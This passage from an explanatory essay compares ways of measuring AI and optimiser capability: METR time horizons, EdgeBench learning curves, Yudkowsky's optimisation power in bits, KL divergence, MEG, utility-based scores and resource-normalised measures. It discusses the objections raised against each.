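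Many of these benchmarks didn't record how long each task took people, so METR estimated the times, and the individual figures are rough. The absolute values are also out of date, and the ratios between domains may have changed. But a gap of 40 to 100 times is too large to be an error in timing. A horizon measured on software doesn't predict the horizon in another field. The rate of growth on software was a better guide to other fields, at least for work on a computer.

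Even within software, success can depend on how the work is judged. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to merge without changes.

### Learning curves over 134 long tasks

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, measures how an agent's work improves over many hours. Its 134 tasks took human experts 57 hours on average, and up to 320. An agent can run its own tests and submit its work to a hidden judge, which returns a score or other feedback. Five models attempted each task three times, for 12 hours each time. The table gives their average scores out of 100.

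| Task family | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | 48.5 | 44.3 | 33.5 | 33.8 | 30.0 |
| Software | 36 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 54.1 | 50.9 | 43.0 |
| Optimisation problems | 19 | 36.5 | 33.6 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 21.5 |
| Professional work | 19 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 38.8 | 43.5 | 37.0 |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | 55.0 | 50.0 | 40.8 | 24.6 | 14.1 |
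| Games | 8 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 16.9 |
| All tasks | 134 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

Opus 4.8 leads in every family, so it would rank first under any weighting of them. The order of GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 depends on the weighting. Without formal mathematics, and with the other five families weighted equally, GLM-5.1 would move ahead of GPT-5.4, by 36.8 to 36.7.

Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 may also be partly due to the set-up. Opus 4.8 mostly ran with a million-token context window, while the GPT models had 256,000 tokens. On 42 of the tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a million tokens than with 200,000, a larger difference than its overall lead of 2.9 points.

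Single runs contained long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the average over all tasks rose smoothly and closely followed

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, and t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that. A larger β means that progress is concentrated in a shorter period. *EdgeBench* explains the shape by supposing that solved parts of a task help to solve the rest. Progress is then fastest when about half is solved, because there is plenty to build on and plenty left to do.

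The curve fits very well, with a typical error of 0.390 points, but three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with errors of 0.398 to 0.404. A straight line against the logarithm of time had a typical error of 0.717. The results are therefore stronger evidence for an S-shape than for this formula or the explanation behind it.

When fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, the curve predicted each model's scores for the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error below one point. These later scores were easy to predict because they changed little. For example, Opus 4.8 had 45.7 points after four hours and 48.1 after six. A straight line through these two scores, plotted against the logarithm of time, gives 52.2 points after 12 hours, close to the actual score of 51.3.

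A rising curve could also be due to luck, since an agent that keeps trying will sometimes hit on a better solution. To check this, the Seed team gave Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six separate two-hour runs, counting only the best of the six. Across 17 tasks, the continuous run averaged 43.0 points and the best of the separate runs averaged 36.1. The agent was therefore using what it had learned earlier in the run, which repeated sampling doesn't allow.

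The Seed team also compared models by how much their scores rose in two hours on 18 tasks where their first attempts were about equally good. This gain doubled roughly every three months among the best models released between September 2025 and April 2026. The trend can't continue for long on the same tasks, because first attempts averaged about 7 points out of 100 and so no model can gain more than about 93.

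None of this tests whether EdgeBench scores predict results on other tasks. The forecasts cover only later hours on the same tasks, and the benchmark leaves out work that depends mainly on vision, where METR's comparison suggests that models may do much worse. The NanoGPT contests provide a small outside check. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 in both METR's trial and Prime Intellect's, as it does on EdgeBench, but one pair of models in two similar contests is weak evidence for a scale meant to cover six kinds of work.

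## Whether the numbers can be converted into one another

The table compares the ways of measuring the seven kinds of system. Chess has two rows because its engines have been measured both by their results and by their moves.

| System | Unit | Baseline | Must the goal be known? | Are resources counted? | What sets the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines, by results | Elo points | The other players in the pool | Yes | No, but tests fix the thinking time | Perfect play against that pool |
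| Chess engines, by moves | Bits | Random legal moves, or a sensible player | Yes | No | The number of moves, and of choices at each |
| Go programs | Elo points | The other players in the pool | Yes | No, but tests fix the thinking time | Perfect play against that pool |
| Planners | Bits | Random legal moves | Yes | No | The length of the solution, and the choices at each step |
| Language models trained on a reward | KL divergence, in nats or bits | The starting model | No | No | How unlikely the rarest answer was before training |
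| Gridworld policies | MEG, in nats or bits | A uniform guess among the actions | Yes, or at least a class of goals | No | The number of decisions, and of actions at each |
| Language-model agents | Effective empowerment, in bits | A prediction that ignores the action | No | No | How varied the actions and their results can be |
| AI research agents | Expenditure horizon, in dollars | Paid human experts | Yes | Yes | Nothing, and an agent that always wins has no horizon |

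Some conversions are simple arithmetic. One nat is 1.44 bits, and 120 Elo points are one bit of odds. But these conversions only change the unit, and two figures in the same unit can still measure different things.

The numbers can also have very different ceilings. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin does not land heads on its next toss. The AI might vaporise the coin and build machinery around a star to check that it was gone. It would still score only about 1 bit, because the goal had an even chance of being met without the AI's interference.

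### One mouse, four numbers

A fair test of whether bits work as a common unit is to apply several measures to the same system. The system here is the mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with some fixed probability. The baseline is a mouse that picks a direction at random, and all figures are in bits.

| How often the mouse finds the cheese | Average optimisation power | KL divergence from the random mouse | MEG | Effective empowerment |
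|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column orders the mice in the opposite way to the two columns before it. Someone who knows where the cheese is can already predict where the perfect mouse will end up, so they learn nothing new from its move, but they can learn where the random mouse will end up only from its move.

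All four measures can be calculated from the success rate here. Working backwards to the rate is less reliable, because a KL divergence of 1 bit fits both a mouse that always finds the cheese and one that never does. In larger problems, even the success rate isn't enough to calculate the other measures, because two language models can pass a test equally often at very different distances from their starting model.

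### Equal bits, unequal problems

Using one measure doesn't make scores comparable across different tasks. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) compared two tasks that each involve filling a file with ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two files qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the file must play as a pleasant song. Far more files qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although writing a song is much harder than repeating a digit.

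Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people immediately see the short program that solves it. Someone who could only try random files and learn whether each one passed would find the task harder than the song.

The computer scientist Shane Legg made a more general objection in the comments on *Optimization*. He argued that a tiny target in an enormous space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if nothing indicates where it is. Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing the optimisation power in a result from the difficulty of getting it and from the intelligence used.

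That answer protects the definition, but it means that equal bits don't imply equal ability. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) illustrated this with two problems. The first is to find the number that must be added to another to give a certain total, which is subtraction. The second is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. If the problems are sized so that a random guess has one chance in a million of solving either, each solution is worth 19.9 bits, but a pocket calculator can find only the first.

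Irrelevant features of a problem can also change the score. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the 2012 post, discussed an agent whose goal is to print the smallest number it can, which is zero. Printing zero scores 33 bits if the agent's printer can handle ten digits and 66 bits if it can handle twenty, though the agent has done nothing more in the second case.

Bits have one property that a common unit needs, since the scores for independent tasks add up. But a system's total can grow without the system becoming more powerful. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* considered a machine that solves a puzzle with eight equally likely states and one solution. It scores 3 bits per run, so using it twice gives a total of 6 bits, while the average stays at 3. The total is a reasonable measure of what a system has done, but the average is a better measure of its ability.

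### What a ranking leaves out

Armstrong's main objection in *How to measure optimisation power* was that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he thought such an AI was nothing to fear.

One reply was that the fault lies in the problem, not the AI. Suppose every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of all solutions have a value of at least 0.99. One bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. But someone who knows only that an AI achieved a hundred more bits can't tell whether its solution is much better.

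Uncertain results make this worse, because average bits don't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. In another of Armstrong's examples, an even gamble between the best and fourth best of eight outcomes averages 2 bits, the same as getting the second best for certain. The two scores stay equal even if the utility of the best outcome rises to ten trillion.

Alex Altair described a related loss in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). Two systems may reach equally good outcomes, each with the same share of possibilities ranked higher. They get the same score even if the higher-ranked possibilities were only slightly better for one system and enormously better for the other, which therefore missed much more.

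*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that ranking outcomes doesn't really avoid the need for numerical values. A ranking alone generally can't determine which of two gambles is better, so one has to convert the ranks into numbers, such as bits. Choosing the gamble with the highest average number of bits then amounts to maximising a reward that rises by one each time the share of outcomes at least as good is halved, whether or not anyone values the outcomes that way.

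### Putting utilities into the formula

Using a utility function does not by itself make the numbers convertible, because utilities have no natural unit or zero. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the preferences they describe, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change the temperature.

John Wentworth connected utility with bits in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). His method turns a utility function u into a set of probabilities:

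P(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Σ 2^u(y)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes y. A code designed for these probabilities uses short descriptions for outcomes with high utility. An outcome x takes −log₂ P(x) bits, which equals a constant minus u(x). Each extra unit of expected utility therefore shortens the average description by exactly one bit, so maximising utility is the same as making the world easy to describe in this code.

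If two outcomes have utilities of 3 and 0, the code uses 0.17 bits for the better one and 3.17 bits for the worse, so moving from the worse to the better saves 3 bits. Doubling both utilities changes no preferences, but the same improvement then saves 6 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* accepts the equivalence but concludes that it gives no useful count of optimisation in bits, because the count is just the gain in utility, measured in arbitrarily chosen units.

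One commenter suggested that real systems may choose better actions with higher probability rather than always choosing the best one. The scale of a system's utilities would then show how large a difference in utility has to be to have much effect on its choices. MEG fits the scale to a system's behaviour in this way, but it measures how predictable the behaviour is, not how good the outcome was.

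*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also tried measuring every utility relative to that of the worst outcome. Its formula takes the expected utility under the baseline, measured this way, and calculates the share that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is the negative logarithm of this share, so rescaling the utilities does not change it.

Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and have utilities of 0, 5 and 10. If a system gets the best one, the share is 10 ÷ 15 and the score is 0.58 bits. If we include a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and zero probability, the original three are 1,000, 1,005 and 1,010 above the new minimum. The share therefore falls to 1,010 ÷ 3,015, and the score rises to 1.58 bits.

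Under the post's formula, making the disaster worse raises the score towards the ranking-only score, which is log₂ 3 here, although the post states that a bad enough disaster makes the score arbitrarily low. Either way, an impossible event changes the result. If the disaster is very bad, the differences between the real outcomes have almost no effect on the score, though the formula was meant to include them.

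Measuring from the average utility under the baseline would remove the disaster's influence, but the formula would then divide by zero, because differences from an average add up to zero.

### Seven requirements

A sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, posted in August 2023, tried to settle whether any formula could work. It considered a score that depends on the baseline distribution, the distribution that an action leads to, and a utility function. The score had to meet these requirements:

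1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities doesn't change it either.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility has a higher score.
6. If one chooses between two actions at random, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of choosing each.
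7. The score is "interesting and not weird". It should offer some insight that expected utility doesn't, and shouldn't depend on things like impossible disasters.

Yudkowsky's original measure meets the second, third and sixth of these, but not the first, fourth or fifth. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle one for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the best and the worst has an expected utility of only 2 but an average score of 0.79 bits. The score for the best outcome can also jump, from 1.58 bits when the middle one is even slightly worse to 0.58 bits when the two are equal.

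The sequel then proves what the first six requirements imply. By the sixth, the score of an action must be the average of some number attached to each outcome. By the fifth, these numbers must rank all gambles exactly as the utilities do. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, on which the theory of expected utility rests, says that two sets of numbers can do this only if they differ by a positive multiplier and a constant. The fourth requirement fixes the constant, because the baseline has to average zero. What remains is

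score = scale × (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the baseline)

One may still choose the scale, which can depend on the baseline and on the utility function.

One commenter had suggested a score of this form, the number of baseline standard deviations by which an action raises expected utility. In the example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the certain middle outcome scores 0.39 and the coin toss −0.20, which now puts them in the right order. Human-normalised Atari scores have the same form, with the gap between human and random play as the unit.

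So the first six requirements mostly reproduce expected utility, which the seventh was meant to exclude. The seventh is informal, so this is not a strict proof that no formula can meet all seven. The sequel calls it moderately strong evidence, and leaves open whether a clever choice of scale could still be interesting.

Altair had suggested dropping the third requirement. In his 2012 proposal, optimisation power is the rate at which expected utility grows, as a proportion of its current size. This definition needs a true zero, and he argued that there is one because a system with no resources can't do anything. However, it is unclear how to find that zero for a chess engine.

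### Garrabrant's proposal

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agents, suggested giving up the sixth requirement instead. He uses KL divergence to measure how much an action disturbs the world. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have raised expected utility at least as much as the action did. If the action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would undo the loss.

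Suppose a coin is fair under the baseline and heads is better than tails. The sequel puts the baseline first in the KL divergence, so an action that makes heads come up 90% of the time scores 0.74 bits. Leaving the coin fair scores zero. Choosing between these two actions with equal probability makes heads come up 70% of the time and scores 0.13 bits, below the average of their scores, 0.37.

In this order, an action that guarantees heads has an infinite score. In the reverse order, it scores 1 bit, the same as its optimisation power. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the reversed version is also the minimum divergence needed to raise a language model's pass rate.

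Garrabrant's measure ignores changes that serve no purpose, such as a greeting that doesn't affect the reward model's score, and so avoids one reason why KL divergence is a poor way to compare training methods. But because of the fifth requirement, it ranks actions on the same problem exactly as expected utility does. The bits would add something only in comparisons between problems, where Legg's objection about easy and hard searches still applies. Giving up the sixth requirement also means that an action's score is no longer the average of scores for single outcomes, so one could score a chess engine's chances but not calculate that score by averaging the scores of individual games.

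The sequel doesn't say how to combine scores over a series of actions. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, required that the information in independent events add up, and the sequel suggests looking for a similar rule for optimisation.

### Whether the baseline belongs to the observer

All these formulas take the baseline as given. Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disputed whether the baseline describes the world or only what an observer believes.

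One of them imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press. The first brings about the best possible world, and the second produces a taco. The first result gets vastly more bits because it is vastly rarer. Another worried that learning how a system works makes its results less surprising, so nothing would be an optimiser to someone who knew everything.

The reply was that the measure was always relative to a prior belief about a world without the optimiser. Suppose someone thinks a room has one chance in 2,048 of ending up tidy without a robot's help. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits. Learning how the robot works doesn't change this score, because the baseline excludes the robot. Becoming surer that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot raises it.

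This answers the worry about perfect knowledge, but two people with different beliefs about untidy rooms will still give the same robot different scores. For repeatable situations, the commenter who described the robot proposed replacing the belief with an experiment that compares how the same messy room turns out with and without the robot. Random legal moves in chess are a baseline of this kind, since anyone can run the program and get the same probabilities.

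Even then, somebody has to decide what "without the robot" means. Altair asked whether the optimiser's matter should be missing, or present but inactive. A commenter on his post suggested replacing the optimiser's outputs with random ones. This handles the two buttons quite well, because if the baseline presses one of them at random, each button is worth 1 bit to someone who wants what it brings. It also avoids penalising a paralysed person for being unable to move.

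Altair objected that random outputs can do much more harm than inaction. For example, random controls would crash a car that would stay parked without a driver. A system that leaves the car parked would therefore score well against a baseline of random outputs and zero against a baseline of inaction. Neither baseline is wrong, but a score is hard to interpret without a description of its baseline.

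*What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) objects that Yudkowsky's definition only describes how one would infer that an optimiser is present, and can't help identify the pace of AI development. That seems right for AI in general, but it is too pessimistic for a single game with a fixed baseline, where a rise in bits does indicate progress.

### Dividing by resources

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this makes little sense. He preferred a production function, which describes how a system's output depends on each input.

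In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky conceded that dividing bits by operations was a very naive method. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the two may not be equally well designed, even if they have the same goal in the same domain. He thought the second was probably better designed.

The ratio is flawed because it rates random search as most intelligent when it stops after one draw. When there are many possible outcomes, one random draw averages 1.44 bits, while the best of sixteen averages 4.9 bits, or only 0.3 bits per draw.

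The choice of resource is another problem. If the resource is time, a chip with twice the clock speed doubles the score of an unchanged program. Counting operations instead of seconds removes this effect but leaves out memory. Combining memory and operations into one total requires a weight for each, and Yudkowsky noted that using market prices as the weights only passes the problem on to whoever sets the prices.

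A discussion under *How to measure optimisation power* concluded instead that the score belongs to the whole system, including its hardware and power supply, because exhaustive search gets a different score if it runs for ten years rather than ten minutes. On that view, a faster chip makes a stronger system. The objection about clock speed applies when someone uses the ratio to judge the program alone.

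Yudkowsky was willing to accept a ranking instead of a number. One system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of systems can't be ranked. A chess tournament with a fixed thinking time produces this kind of ranking.

One can also fix the result and compare the resources needed to reach it, which does give a number. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* uses a measure called compute-equivalent gain. If a new algorithm lets developers train a language model to the same prediction error with half the computation, its gain is 2. The gain doesn't depend on the computer's clock speed or the unit used to measure error. It may vary with scale, though. Epoch AI tested several advances on a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion, because it suspected that the most important ones depend on how much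 computation is available.

### Comparisons that hold

The safest comparisons use the same environment, goal and baseline. A difference of one bit between two results then means that the baseline would match or beat the better result half as often as the worse one. For systems that sometimes fail, one can compare chances of success directly, and the baseline cancels out, as it did for the Sokoban network before and after its extra steps. The systems can be completely different, such as a person, a planner and a neural network solving the same puzzle.

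If two figures differ only in their baseline, anyone who knows the probabilities under both baselines can convert one into the other. For example, the 205 bits for forty correct chess moves become 63 bits against a more sensible baseline player, and the Tower of Hanoi figures convert in the same way. Nobody has those probabilities for an AI agent on a live website, so its figures can't be converted.

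A shared reference can connect problems that have no outcomes in common. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests picking one agent as a measuring stick and asking how much better or worse others do in its place. In practice the measuring stick is usually a human. Hours of skilled human work are a common unit for programming tasks and mathematics problems, so one can measure how long a task an AI system can complete in either field. The results may still differ greatly between fields, as METR found for software and computer use, because the system is stronger relative to humans in some fields than in others.

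Human references can also be partly converted into each other. METR valued expert work on the NanoGPT contest at $150 an hour, so the $3,300 expenditure horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 would pay for 22 hours of it. This doesn't mean the model has a 22-hour time horizon, because time horizons apply to tasks that a model can finish, and the contest is open-ended.
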